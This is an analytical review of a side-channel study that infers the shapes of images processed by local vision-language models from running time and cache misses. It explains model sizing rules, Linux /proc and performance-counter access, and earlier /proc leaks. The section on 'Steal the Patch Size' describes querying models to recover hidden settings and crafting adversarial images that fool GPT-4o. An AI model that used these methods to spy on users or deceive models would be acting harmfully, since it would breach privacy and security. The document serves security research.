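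The cache counts vary more, with about 6% more misses for X-rays than for noise. Hadad and Guri suggest that the vision encoder uses less memory on noise because it finds few meaningful features there, while detailed images make it handle more data. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how the model works, because the encoder performs the same multiplications on the same amount of data for all images of the same size, and has no step that skips an image with nothing recognisable in it.

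Reply length may be a better explanation. The processor fetches data from memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so reading 4 gigabytes of weights for one output token can cause more than 60 million cache misses. About 16 additional tokens would therefore cause the one billion extra misses that separate X-rays from noise. A model may well write a longer reply about an X-ray than about random dots, and Zhan and colleagues found much larger differences in reply length between simple and crowded pictures. Sixteen tokens would also account for the three-second difference in time if each took about 0.2 seconds and the times covered the whole run.

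The AMD results count against this explanation, because longer replies should have raised the number of misses on either computer, yet noise and X-rays both produced 4.6 billion on the AMD one. The two processors may count different events as misses, which would also help explain why the AMD total is so much lower. Hadad and Guri attribute the lack of a difference to the AMD chip's larger cache, but a program on one core can use only 32 megabytes of it, almost the same as on the Intel chip. Repeating the test with every reply limited to one token would show whether reply length is responsible.

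Reading cache-miss counts also requires more access than timing does. Linux has a setting that controls which programs can use the processor's performance counters, and the researchers set it to its most permissive value while collecting data. They say the attack itself would work at a stricter setting.

### Combining time and cache misses

In their final test, Hadad and Guri tried to identify four kinds of image from the running time and the number of cache misses together. They gave each kind a fixed shape:

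| Label | Shape | Generated content | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical report | 1:2 | Sparse text | 92% | 73% |
| Chest X-ray | 1:2 | Dense structure | 78% | 93% |
| Encrypted data | Square | Random noise | 79% | 100% |
| Technical schematic | Square | Dense structure | 100% | 67% |

The classifier was a small decision tree that asked up to three yes-or-no questions about the two measurements. The researchers trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. Recall is the share of images of a given kind that the classifier identified correctly. Precision is the share of its guesses for that kind that were right.

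The classifier was right 84% of the time and never confused a tall image with a square one. It first separated the shapes by checking whether the run took more than 80 seconds, then used cache misses to separate the two kinds of content within each shape.

Timing alone would have been right only slightly more than half the time, because it narrows the choice to two labels and the observer then has to guess between them. Timing provides about 1 of the 2 bits needed to choose among four equally common labels, and the cache counts add about 0.4 bits. The paper does not state how many images were in this test. The percentages would fit a test set of as few as 50 images, in which case the margin of error on the 84% would be about 10 percentage points.

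The researchers emphasise the high recall for X-rays and encrypted data, which they consider the most sensitive categories. But the classifier achieves this partly by using those labels too often. It labelled a third of the schematics as encrypted data and 27% of the medical reports as X-rays. These errors matter more when the sensitive category is rare. If only one in 20 of a clinic's tall images were an X-ray and the rest were reports, the classifier would, at the same error rates, still flag 93% of the X-rays, but only about 15% of the images it flagged as X-rays would be X-rays.

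The labels also make the timing result look more informative than it is. Timing separated medical reports from schematics because the researchers made every report tall and every schematic square. If they had swapped the shapes, the same times would have matched the opposite labels. The X-rays and schematics came from the same image generator, so shape was the main difference between them.

Real files do not follow these pairings. A common size for chest X-rays, 35×43 centimetres, has a ratio of 1.23, so a large scan would produce five crops, the same number as an A4 report or a square schematic. In a later discussion of clinics, Hadad and Guri describe X-rays as square or landscape, although those in their experiment were tall.

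## LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL: fixed size and native resolution compared

Hadad and Guri also timed LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5 does the same amount of work for every image, which makes it a useful control. Qwen2-VL does more work for images with more pixels, whatever their shape.

LLaVA-1.5 pads each image to a square and then resizes it to 336×336 pixels, so a passport photo and a panorama both become 576 visual tokens (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). Liu, Li and colleagues chose 336 pixels because that was the highest resolution available in CLIP, the family of vision encoders they used (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). They also tried a version that split images into pieces, an early form of AnyRes.

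LLaVA-1.5 took nearly the same time on Hadad and Guri's square images as on their 1:2 images, which helps rule out other explanations for the gap in LLaVA-NeXT. If something about the image files or the measuring script had made squares slower, LLaVA-1.5 should have been slower on them too.

The control covers only the part of the run that llama.cpp's prompt clock measures, so the time taken to decode the file and write the reply would still vary.

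### How Qwen2-VL sizes an image

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, call the model's method of processing each image at or near its own size "Naive Dynamic Resolution". The patches are 14×14 pixels, and the model merges them two by two, so each visual token covers 28×28 pixels. A 224×224 image gives 8×8, or 64, tokens. (The paper counts 66, because the model adds a marker at each end.)

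Few images have sides that are exact multiples of 28, so the program has to adjust them first. A copy of the image-processing code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows how:

1. It rounds the height and the width separately to the nearest multiple of 28.
2. If the result has more pixels than an upper limit, it goes back to the original dimensions, shrinks both by the same factor to meet the limit, and rounds each down to a multiple of 28.
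3. If the result has fewer pixels than a lower limit, it enlarges both dimensions in the same way and rounds each up.

The number of visual tokens is then:

tokens = (adjusted width ÷ 28) × (adjusted height ÷ 28)

Between the limits, this is roughly the image's pixel count divided by 784.

The limits depend on the settings, and the defaults in that code allow 4 to 1,280 tokens per image. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives a default range of 4 to 16,384 and suggests 256 to 1,280 for users who want to save time and memory. Other software, including llama.cpp, has its own version of this step and may use different limits.

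Letting the token count vary can improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared it with several fixed counts, using the version of Qwen2-VL with about seven billion parameters, and found that no single fixed count was best on every test. With variable sizing, images averaged 1,924 tokens and the model scored 866 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. It scored 828 with 576 tokens for every image and 786 with 3,136, probably because the test includes many tiny images that the model reads worse when the program enlarges them too much. On InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, 3,136 tokens did slightly better than variable sizing, at 77.3 against 75.9.

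### Area instead of shape

The table compares the number of visual tokens that four images produce in the three models. The LLaVA-NeXT figures are for llama.cpp, and the Qwen2-VL figures assume that each image falls between the limits.

| Image | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 672×672 | 576 | 2,880 | 24×24 = 576 |
| 336×672 | 576 | 1,728 | 12×24 = 288 |
| 476×952 | 576 | 1,728 | 17×34 = 578 |
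| 672×1344 | 576 | 1,728 | 24×48 = 1,152 |

Qwen2-VL gives the 672×672 square and the 476×952 image almost the same number of tokens because they have almost the same number of pixels, despite their different shapes. The three 1:2 images have the same shape, but the largest gets four times as many tokens as the smallest. LLaVA-NeXT, by contrast, gives all three 1:2 images the same number of tokens and gives the square more.

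Running time in Qwen2-VL therefore reveals an image's area, meaning its total pixel count, but not its aspect ratio, because images of different shapes can produce the same number of tokens. A 504×896 video frame (18×32 tokens), a 252×1792 banner (9×64) and the 672×672 square (24×24) all produce 576. Turning an image on its side doesn't change the count either, because it only swaps the width and height.

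An image's area can still be informative. The next table gives Qwen2-VL's token counts for some everyday images, under the model card's default upper limit and under the smaller upper limit of 1,280.

| Image | Up to 16,384 tokens | Up to 1,280 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail, 300×300 | 121 | 121 |
| Video frame, 1080×1920 | 2,691 | 1,222 |
| Phone screenshot, 1080×2340 | 3,276 | 1,248 |
| A4 page at 300 dots per inch | 11,125 | 1,260 |
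| 3:4 phone photo, 3024×4032 | 15,552 | 1,230 |

LLaVA-NeXT turns the video frame, the A4 page and the photo into five crops each, so an observer cannot tell them apart. With the higher limit, Qwen2-VL gives the photo nearly six times as many tokens as the video frame. An observer who knew that a user's images came from one phone and one scanner could probably tell from each image's area which device it came from, and so infer its shape.

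Without such knowledge, many different images could explain the same running time. For example, an A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch gives 2,772 tokens, only 3% more than the video frame.

With the lower limit, all four large images are within about 3% of each other because the program has shrunk them to nearly the same area. The remaining differences come from rounding, and a small change in the length of the reply could easily hide them. An observer could still tell a large image from a thumbnail.

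In principle, native resolution can leak more than LLaVA-NeXT's crop count, which provides at most 2 bits. If an observer could measure the token count to within 5% either way, the range from 4 to 16,384 tokens would contain about 85 distinguishable levels, or at most 6.4 bits. The practical figure would be lower, because real images cluster around a few sizes and fixed overhead takes up most of the running time for very small images.

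### Reading the 60% slowdown

Hadad and Guri found that Qwen2-VL took about 60% longer on square images than on 1:2 images. Qwen2-VL does not split images into a grid of crops, so the squares must have taken longer because they had more pixels. Hadad and Guri instead group the model with LLaVA-NeXT under AnyRes and attribute the difference to the number of crops. The 60% figure is close to the 5-to-3 ratio between LLaVA-NeXT's crop counts, but this is a coincidence.

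The paper does not give the pixel sizes of the images in this test. It gives 672×672 only for the separate test of different kinds of content. If the squares in the shape test were also 672×672, the expected result depends entirely on how the researchers made the 1:2 images:

- With the same long side (336×672), the square has twice as many tokens and should take longer.
- With the same area (476×952), the two should take about the same time.
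- With the same short side (672×1344), the square has half as many tokens and should be faster.

The reported slowdown fits only 1:2 images with a smaller area than the squares, and 336×672 is the obvious candidate. Twice the tokens would not mean twice the time if part of the work were the same for both shapes. Let F be that fixed time and c the time per visual token. A 60% slowdown means that:

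F + 576c = 1.6 × (F + 288c)

This gives F = 192c, so the fixed work would have to equal the work of processing 192 visual tokens. A long text prompt could account for this, but a short question would not. The prompt is unknown, so the sizes remain a guess.

The timings are good evidence that how much work Qwen2-VL does depends on the image. They do not support Hadad and Guri's broader statement that timing in models such as Qwen2-VL allows "reliable inference of image dimensions", because time gives at most the product of the width and height. Running the same test with a 476×952 image would distinguish native resolution from a grid like LLaVA-NeXT's, since only the grid would make that image faster to process than the square one.

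An observer who applied the experiment's pattern to real images could label square images as tall and tall images as square. Qwen2-VL turns a 1080×1080 picture into 1,521 tokens and a 1080×2340 screenshot into 3,276, so the screenshot should take about twice as long, whereas the experiment's pattern would predict less time.

The vision encoder also matters more in this model than in LLaVA. It has 675 million parameters in every version of Qwen2-VL and processes four patches for each visual token. Judging by parameter counts, it does roughly 64% of the arithmetic for an image in the smallest version, whose language model has 1.5 billion parameters, and about 26% in the version whose language model has 7.6 billion. If Hadad and Guri's log left out the encoder's running time, the full gap in seconds between the two shapes would be noticeably larger than the logged one.

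### Newer models: Qwen3-VL, InternVL and Gemma 4

Alibaba kept native resolution in later models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that takes images at native resolution and produces a variable number of tokens. Its patches are now 16×16 pixels, so each token covers 32×32 pixels after merging. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896×896 image gives 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3.8 still used the same patch size and merging as Qwen3-VL in November 2026, according to *ResVision* (2026). Running time in these models should reveal an image's area, as in Qwen2-VL, but in slightly coarser steps.

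*Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), which introduced Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL 2.5, explains that the model divides an image into crops of 448×448 pixels according to the image's aspect ratio and resolution. Each crop becomes 256 visual tokens. *ERASE* (2026) notes that InternVL3 picks the grid of crops by aspect ratio and adds an overview of the whole image.

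Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, resized test images to sizes from 224 pixels up to 8K and ran them through 26 InternVL and Qwen models. As the images grew, the number of visual tokens rose substantially in the Qwen models but changed little in InternVL. They were studying accuracy, not privacy, but the result implies that running time should mainly reveal an image's area in the Qwen models and its shape in InternVL.

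InternVL's running time can reveal an image's shape more precisely than LLaVA-NeXT's because InternVL has more grids to choose from. Suppose the program allows up to 12 crops plus the overview and picks the grid whose width divided by height is closest to the image's. A 3:4 photo matches a 3×4 grid exactly and gives 13 crops, including the overview. An upright A4 page has a ratio of 0.707, which is slightly closer to 2×3 (0.667) than to 3×4 (0.75), so it gives seven. The photo would need almost twice as much work as the page.

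Under the same rule, turning the A4 page on its side changes its ratio to 1.415, which is closer to 4×3 (1.333) than to 3×2 (1.5), so the number of crops rises from seven to 13. Running time could then reveal the page's orientation, unlike in LLaVA-NeXT or Qwen2-VL. Since 2026, llama.cpp has chosen InternVL's grid by usable pixels, so an upright A4 page would get the 3×4 grid there if that grid is on the list. The same model and page could therefore give seven crops in one program and 13 in another.

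The running time of one InternVL variant may also leak something about an image's content. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes InternVL3.5-Flash, in which a small network called a router gives each crop either 256 tokens or 64, depending on how much meaningful detail the crop contains. This halves the number of visual tokens overall, which implies that about two-thirds of crops get 64. If the router handled every crop separately, an image with 13 crops could produce anywhere from 832 to 3,328 tokens, so a mostly blank page might finish sooner than a dense diagram of the same size. Hadad and Guri found that content barely affects the time in LLaVA-NeXT, but that model has no such router, so the finding can't be assumed to hold for InternVL3.5-Flash.

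Google's Gemma 4 comes close to a fixed amount of work. The user or application sets a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens per image, as Google's *Vision understanding* explains. The program then scales every image, large or small, to fill the budget. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder uses 16×16-pixel patches and pools them in 3×3 blocks, so each token covers 48×48 pixels. For an image of height H and width W and a budget of N tokens, the scaling factor is:

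f = √(N × 48² ÷ (H × W))

The program multiplies both sides by f and rounds each down to a multiple of 48. With a budget of 280, a square becomes 16×16 blocks, or 256 tokens, and an A4 page becomes 14×19, or 266. The count stays between 253 and 266 for common shapes, including phone screenshots and 1:2 images, so running time would reveal almost nothing about area and very little about shape. Only extremely narrow images stand out, because rounding down removes a larger share of their short side. A strip 18 times as long as it is wide gives 210 tokens.

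*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), which tests models on images of tables, describes Gemma 4's token count as independent of an image's dimensions and lists the possible counts as 64, 121, 256, 529 and 1,089. The algorithm produces these counts for square images under the five budgets. Other shapes give slightly different counts, so the description is a good approximation.

The budget affects the running time much more than the image does. Google recommends high budgets for fine detail and low ones for tasks such as analysing video frames, so an observer might learn what kind of task the user has set. The default budget can also change. In *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, lucianommartins proposed quadrupling it on Gemma 4's Hugging Face page. An observer unaware of such a change could mistake it for a change in the user's images.

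### What an observer needs to know

An observer needs to know the model's sizing rule to interpret a running time. If the observer works out that an image produced 784 visual tokens, the image could be 784×784 pixels in Qwen2-VL or 896×896 in Qwen3-VL, which is about 31% more pixels. In either model, it could also be a longer, narrower image of the same area. LLaVA-1.5 cannot produce that count from a single image.

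Timing many of the user's images could help identify the model, because the pattern of times differs between models. LLaVA-NeXT's times should fall into a few groups, whereas Qwen2-VL's should spread out with image size.

### Recovering the sizing rule by asking questions

Developers of open models publish these settings, but companies that offer models only over the internet often do not. In *Steal the Patch Size*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered some of the unpublished settings by sending images to a model and reading its answers, without measuring its running time.

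The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, showed the model pictures of a 6×6 grid of coloured squares and asked how many squares there were along each side. A person can answer by looking at the edges between colours, but a vision encoder can miss those edges if each square is a whole number of patches wide, because every patch then contains a single colour. If the encoder uses 14-pixel patches, for example, the model should do unusually badly when the squares are 28, 42 or 56 pixels wide, and the spacing between those widths reveals the patch size.

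The attack has up to three stages:

1. The researchers vary the width of the coloured squares and look for regular drops in accuracy. Regular drops suggest that the model processes images at or near their own size, and the spacing gives the patch size.
2. If there are no regular drops, the model may be resizing every image to a fixed square. The researchers place the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas and repeat the test with several canvas sizes. If the canvas is L pixels wide, the model resizes it to S pixels and its patches are P pixels wide, then the drops should come every P×L/S pixels. This gives the ratio S/P.
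3. To find S itself, they resize test images to each candidate size before sending them. Resizing to the correct size should change the model's answers least.

OpenAI's GPT-4o needed all three stages. On canvases 448, 480, 512 and 544 pixels wide, the drops came every 14, 15, 16 and 17 pixels respectively, so S was 32 times P. In the final stage, 512 matched the original answer clearly more often than each of the other sizes did. In the comparison with 448, for example, 512 alone matched in 320 cases and 448 alone in 109. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o resized images to 512×512 pixels and used 16-pixel patches.

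| Model | Inferred sizing | Inferred patch size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Varies with the image | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Varies with the image | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | Varies with the image | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Varies with the image | 16 |
| GPT-4o | Fixed, 512×512 | 16 |

The results for the two Qwen models match their published settings. There is no such check for the Claude and GPT models. The researchers also tested InternVL3.5 and correctly identified its 448-pixel input size.

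A full run used about 48,000 queries. Hu and colleagues say the pattern is already visible with a sixth as many images, which would cost roughly $10 to $50. They then used the recovered settings to design altered images that one model would misidentify and another would not. GPT-4o misidentified 86.5% of the images aimed at it, while Claude 3.7 misidentified 4.5% of them. When the images were designed without the settings, the figures were 78.5% and 13.5%.

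The method finds the patch size but not the number of patches merged into each token, the pixel limits or the lists of grids, which matter for interpreting running times. All the test images were square, so it also could not show how a model treats other shapes.

Its "fixed" label can also be misleading. The method groups InternVL with GPT-4o as resizing images to a fixed size, but InternVL can split an image into several crops of that size, and its running time varies with the number of crops. The researchers mostly used GPT-4o's low-detail setting. According to OpenAI's documentation, the high-detail setting adds more crops. Accuracy also dropped at the high-detail setting, so the test does not detect the extra work.

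A passive observer on the user's computer could not run this test on the user's model, because it sends no input to the model. It would rarely need to, since most local models are open and the observer could look up their rules or test the models on another machine. The user's own settings, such as Qwen2-VL's pixel limits or Gemma 4's token budget, are harder to discover, and this method does not recover them.

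## Linux accounting files: what an unprivileged program can read

Hadad and Guri took their published running times from llama.cpp's own log. An observer outside the model needs another way to time it, and Hadad and Guri suggest /proc/stat, where Linux reports how busy the processor has been. Linux generates the contents of /proc/stat each time a program reads it, rather than storing them on disk. On an ordinary desktop, a program running under any account can read it.

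### From processor time to running time

The file has one line for the processor as a whole and one for each core. According to the Linux manual page *proc_stat(5)*, each line lists the time spent in up to ten states. Five of them matter here:

- **user:** running ordinary programs
- **nice:** running low-priority programs
- **system:** running the kernel, the central part of the operating system
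- **idle:** doing nothing
- **iowait:** doing nothing while a program waits for a disk or another device

The counts start at boot and are usually in hundredths of a second. In the manual's example, the user count for the whole processor is 10,132,153, or about 28 hours of work across all cores.

To time a model, the observer reads the file repeatedly and subtracts each reading from the next. If it reads twice a second, a fully busy core adds about 50 units between readings and an idle core adds almost none. When a model starts work on eight cores, the total jumps to about 400 units per half-second and stays there until the reply is complete. The estimate is then:

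running time ≈ time of last busy reading − time of first busy reading

With two readings a second, the measured running time can be off by up to half a second. The gap between square and 1:2 images was 11 seconds on the AMD computer and 62 seconds on the Intel one, so even a reading every two seconds would be enough to tell them apart.

The observer can also add up the units. Eight cores working for 29 seconds add 23,200 units, and 18 seconds of the same work adds 14,400. The line for the whole processor gives the right total even if Linux moves the model from core to core.

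Other lines in the file help a program find the start of a run. One shows how many processes have started since the computer booted, and another shows how many are ready to run. Starting llama.cpp from a command line raises the first count just before the processor becomes busy.

If the model is not yet in memory, the run may begin with several seconds of reading from disk, during which the cores do little. According to the manual, the iowait figure is unreliable and can even decrease, so the observer would do better to start timing when the user figure begins to rise.

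/proc/stat does not name the program doing the work, so eight cores that stay busy for half a minute could also be exporting a video.

### Figures for a single process

Linux provides information about each process in a directory named after its process number, /proc/[pid]. *The /proc Filesystem* (Bowden and Bauer, 1999), the kernel's own guide, which other developers have since extended, lists the contents of each directory, including the program's name, full command line, memory use and processor time used. By default, every user can read this information about every other user's processes.

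Per-process files such as /proc/[pid]/stat are more useful to an observer than /proc/stat because the observer can find the llama.cpp process by name and track its processor time separately from that of other programs, such as a video export. Hadad and Guri give only /proc/stat as an example in their threat model.

The command line may reveal more than the timing. llama.cpp's command-line program takes the image's path as an argument, so another user could see a file name such as "biopsy-results.png" while the model runs. Hadad and Guri's test script seems to have started llama.cpp afresh for each image, so the path of every test image was probably readable. Applications that load the model once and pass images to it internally do not expose file names in this way.

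An administrator can restrict the per-process directories with an option called hidepid, which has four modes:

| Mode | What a program sees of other users' processes |
|---|---|
| 0 (default) | The directories and most of their contents |
| 1 | That the directories exist, but not their contents |
| 2 | No directories |
| 4 | Only the processes that it has permission to inspect as a debugger |

Modes 1 and 2 separate users from one another, but a program can still see the figures for everything that runs under its own account. These modes would therefore not hinder the observer that Hadad and Guri describe.

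No hidepid mode hides /proc/stat, because only a separate option, subset=pid, removes the system-wide files. The kernel guide says mode 1 makes it impossible to learn whether another user is running a particular program, "given the program doesn't reveal itself by its behaviour". A model that occupies eight cores for half a minute does reveal itself, because /proc/stat records the CPU time.

### Keystrokes and web pages

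Researchers were recovering secrets from these files long before local vision-language models existed. In 2009, Zhang and Wang used them to work out when another user was pressing keys (*Peeping Tom in the Neighborhood*). At the time, each process's stat file included its stack pointer, a memory address that changes as the program moves between tasks. When a user types a letter, the program makes a series of requests to the operating system, and the stack pointer takes a recognisable series of values.

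In the text editor vim, typing one letter caused 17 requests. The observing program, running on another core, read the file continuously but caught only some of the 17 values. These were enough to recognise a keypress, and the program measured the intervals between keys to within a millisecond.

Those intervals give clues to the text because a typist takes longer to type some pairs of keys than others. Zhang and Wang first measured how one person typed 225 pairs, then tried to recover three random eight-character passwords. With a single recording, they had to search about 7% of the possible passwords on average before finding the right one. With 50 recordings of the same password, they had to search only 0.05% to 0.39%.

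A check of eight Linux distributions found that all of them published the stack pointer. Linux has since stopped publishing it for running processes, which was an easy change to make because ordinary programs had no use for it.

Memory use is harder to remove because system monitors display it. In *Memento* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov used it to identify the web pages that another user was visiting. While a page loaded, their program repeatedly read the browser's memory size from /proc/[pid]/statm. It counted how often each size occurred and compared the counts with a database of patterns recorded in advance.

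The researchers recorded patterns for the front pages of 100,000 popular websites. Depending on the browser, 30% to 50% of the pages they tested were distinguishable, meaning that a page's pattern stayed similar across visits and differed from those of other pages. They then made the matching rule strict enough to produce no false matches in their test set. Under that rule, about three-quarters of the distinguishable pages in Chrome and Firefox matched on at least one visit in five, and a quarter matched on every visit.

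Each of twenty pages also produced the same pattern on ten machines with different processors and amounts of memory. Running time, by contrast, varies between computers, as it did between Hadad and Guri's two.

### Could memory use reveal an image's size?

Jana and Shmatikov found that pages with many large pictures were especially easy to recognise. To display a picture, Firefox reserved enough memory for the uncompressed pixels and released it afterwards. If that memory exceeded 4 megabytes, it went straight back to the operating system, and the observer could see the drop in Firefox's memory use.

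llama.cpp also uncompresses each image first. At three bytes per pixel, a 3024×4032 photo needs about 36.6 megabytes and an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch about 26.1. LLaVA-NeXT divides both into five crops, so running time would barely distinguish them, but a program that read llama.cpp's memory size at the right moment might. Linux reports memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes, each of which holds about 1,365 pixels, so the estimate of the pixel count could in principle be very fine.

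llama.cpp reserves memory for other purposes around the same time and may hold the uncompressed image only briefly. Hadad and Guri did not measure memory use, so whether this would work is unknown. An observer would also need access to the model's per-process directory, which hidepid can deny to other users.

### What Android closed, and what it left open

On Android, each app runs under its own user account, so the attacks described above let one app spy on another. Android's developers responded by restricting access to the files in stages. Starting with Android 6, ordinary apps could no longer read the directories of system processes. Android 7 turned on hidepid mode 2, which limited each app to the directories of its own processes.

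Spreitzer, Kirchengast and colleagues (2018), in *ProcHarvester*, tested how much the remaining system-wide files gave away. Earlier researchers had looked for leaks by hand. ProcHarvester does it automatically:

1. It starts an app on the phone, many times over, while recording every number in /proc that changes often enough.
2. It compares the recordings, using a method that tolerates delays and differences in speed.
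3. It lists the numbers whose changes best identify the app.

On Android 7, the best single number for telling 100 apps apart was a count of memory pages in /proc/vmstat, which identified the right app 82% of the time. A vote among several numbers raised this to 96%. The same approach was 94% accurate at identifying which of 20 websites the user had opened. The researchers recorded the reference patterns on the phone they attacked, so accuracy might be lower on a different phone.

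Android 8 stopped apps from reading /proc/vmstat and /proc/interrupts, a file that counts signals from hardware such as the screen. Most of the information in /proc/vmstat was still available in /proc/meminfo, which ProcHarvester used to identify apps with 87% accuracy. That test used an emulator and only 20 apps, which makes guessing easier. Android 8 therefore probably hindered the attack more than the fall in accuracy from 96% to 87% suggests.

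Android 8 also closed /proc/stat to ordinary apps, so many processor-monitoring apps stopped working. Hadad and Guri's proposed method therefore does not work on current Android phones, although an app might find another sign that the processor is busy. The system-wide files were enough to identify an app starting, which causes a much smaller disturbance than running a vision-language model.

### Containers and desktop sandboxes

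A container runs a program with its own files and its own list of processes, but shares the kernel with everything else on the computer. Linux gives each such list, called a process namespace, a separate /proc, so a program in one container cannot read the memory use or command line of a model in another.

A process namespace does not separate the processor totals by container. With Docker, the most widely used container software, /proc/stat inside a container normally still shows how busy the whole machine is. Some container systems replace the file with one that counts only the container's own work, but an administrator has to set this up.

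Flatpak, a packaging system for Linux desktop applications, also gives each application its own process namespace and normally leaves /proc/stat readable. Jana and Shmatikov pointed out in 2012 that even if a system hides other users' processes completely, totals such as free memory remain and can reflect what a hidden process is doing, though less precisely.

### Would the observer need the timing?

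Hadad and Guri assume that the observer runs under the same account as the model. Such an observer can normally open the user's pictures directly, and it may find the path to the right one in llama.cpp's command line. If that path is relative, the observer can complete it using the link to the program's working directory in the process's /proc directory.

Hadad and Guri also assume that the observer cannot read the model's memory or capture the screen, but Linux prevents this less reliably than they imply. A program can attach as a debugger to another program running under the same account and read its memory, unless a setting blocks this, as Ubuntu's default does. On desktops that still use the older X11 display system, any of the user's programs can capture the screen.

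The timing could still help such an observer in a few cases. An image may never exist as an ordinary file, for instance if the user pastes a screenshot into the application or the application decrypts a scan in memory. Security software may also notice a program that opens hundreds of private pictures, whereas system monitors routinely read /proc/stat. These cases are narrower than the general threat to local models that the paper describes.

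The leak matters more when the observer cannot open the image:

| Observer | Can it open the image? | Can it read the model's per-process figures? | Can it read /proc/stat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted program, same account | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Another user's program | Usually not | Yes, unless hidepid is on | Yes |
| Sandboxed desktop application | Only if it has access to the folder | No | Usually |
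| Program in another container | Only if the containers share the folder | No | Usually |
| Another app on Android 8 or later | Not without permission | No | No |

A shared workstation in a hospital or university is probably the clearest case. Researchers may have separate accounts or containers, and file permissions keep them out of each other's scans, but all of them can see how busy the processor is. A user with an account could also read the per-process figures, which would give a cleaner measurement than a program in a container could get.

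Sandboxed desktop applications are a less certain case because many can read the user's whole home folder. An application with that access has as little use for the timing as an unrestricted one.

No published test of the image leak has included any of these observers. Hadad and Guri ran their model and their measuring program on the same system with no sandbox between them.

### Performance counters need a separate permission

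Cache misses, the other measurement in Hadad and Guri's attack, come from performance counters, which are circuits in the processor that count hardware events. Programs read them through a different part of Linux, and a setting called perf_event_paranoid controls who may do so. Higher levels are stricter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security* defines levels −1 to 2, and Debian and Ubuntu have added their own:

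| Level | What an unprivileged program may monitor |
|---|---|
| −1 | Everything, without restriction |
| 0 | Individual processes and the whole system |
| 1 | Individual processes only |
| 2 | Individual processes only, and not the kernel's work on their behalf |
| 3 (Debian) and 4 (Ubuntu) | Nothing |

Hadad and Guri collected their data at level −1, but they write that the attack needs only level 2 or lower, which they describe as the default in common distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian.

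The main Linux kernel defaults to level 2, as confirmed by Sysctl Explorer's *perf_event_paranoid*, a copy of the official reference. Debian and Ubuntu modify that kernel before they distribute it. In *Allow further restriction of perf_event_open*, Hutchings (2022) describes a patch that denies ordinary users all counter access at level 3 or above and includes an option to make this restriction the default.

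Debian had turned the option on by 2018, when Budankov (2018), in *introduce perf-security.rst file*, proposed a page of kernel documentation that listed level 3 as the default on Debian and Android. The kernel's maintainers had refused to adopt the level, so the final documentation leaves it out, which may explain why level 2 looks like the strictest setting available. Hohe (2021), in *CAP_PERFMON should override kernel.perf_event_paranoid=3*, shows that Debian still had the extra level three years later and complains that it also blocked programs to which an administrator had given a special monitoring privilege.

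Ubuntu followed Debian in 2016, after the developer Kees Cook asked for a way to block ordinary users from the counters (Cook, *Provide kernel.perf_event_paranoid sysctl level 3*).

Ubuntu now treats unrestricted access to `perf_event_open` as a bug. Cascardo's *perf_event_open is not restricted to admin by default* reports that Ubuntu's Raspberry Pi kernel lacked the restriction, which Ubuntu's developers then fixed. The test for the fix was whether an ordinary user's attempt to count events failed.

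By November 2025, Ubuntu had a still stricter level, level 4. The test output in Ubuntu's *CAP_PERFMON insufficient to get perf data* shows a machine at this level refusing the counters even to a program with the monitoring privilege CAP_PERFMON. Pellizzer's *Allow CAP_PERFMON for paranoid level 4* proposes letting such programs read the counters, but an administrator would still have to grant the privilege. An ordinary program on a current Ubuntu or Debian system therefore cannot read cache misses unless someone has relaxed the setting.

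Hadad and Guri also argue that AI developers often relax it to measure their own software's performance. That is plausible for developers, but the clinics and law offices in the paper's examples have little reason to do the same.

Even at level 2, a program needs permission to inspect another process before it can monitor it, which in practice usually means running under the same account. A program that could count the model's cache misses could therefore usually open the image as well. A program could instead count its own cache misses and look for signs that the model was competing for the cache, but the paper's figures appear to come from monitoring the model directly, so they do not show how well this would work.

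Reading /proc/stat does not involve the counters at all, and the timing leak works the same way at every level of the setting.

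## A computer in ordinary use: what makes the timing reliable or noisy

Hadad and Guri pinned the model to one core and normally left the rest of the computer idle. People who use a model for work have a browser open, ask questions of different lengths and run their laptops on battery, all of which changes the running time. An observer who sees the processor busy for 29 seconds cannot tell from that figure alone whether the image, the question or a video call was responsible.

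A change that affects every run equally hinders the observer only slightly. If an application sends the model the same 500 tokens of instructions with each image, every run takes a few seconds longer, but the time difference between crop counts stays the same, so the observer only has to move the cut-off. Changes that vary from run to run are a bigger problem because they spread out the times for each crop count until the groups overlap.

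### How much noise the gap can absorb

Suppose that two kinds of image are equally common and that their average running times differ by Δ seconds. Suppose also that individual times vary around each average in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ seconds. The best cut-off is halfway between the two averages. The observer guesses wrong whenever noise moves a time past it, a distance of Δ/2, so:

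error rate = Φ(−Δ/2σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The noise levels in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Gap (Δ) | Noise (σ) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 s | 1 s | About 1 in 50 million |
| 11 s | 5 s | 14% |
| 5.5 s | 1 s | 0.3% |
| 0.1 s | 0.01 s | Less than 1 in a million |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 31% |

The gap in running time between square and 1:2 images is 11 seconds on the AMD computer, and the expected gap for a single crop is 5.5 seconds. A fast graphics card might produce a gap closer to 0.1 seconds.

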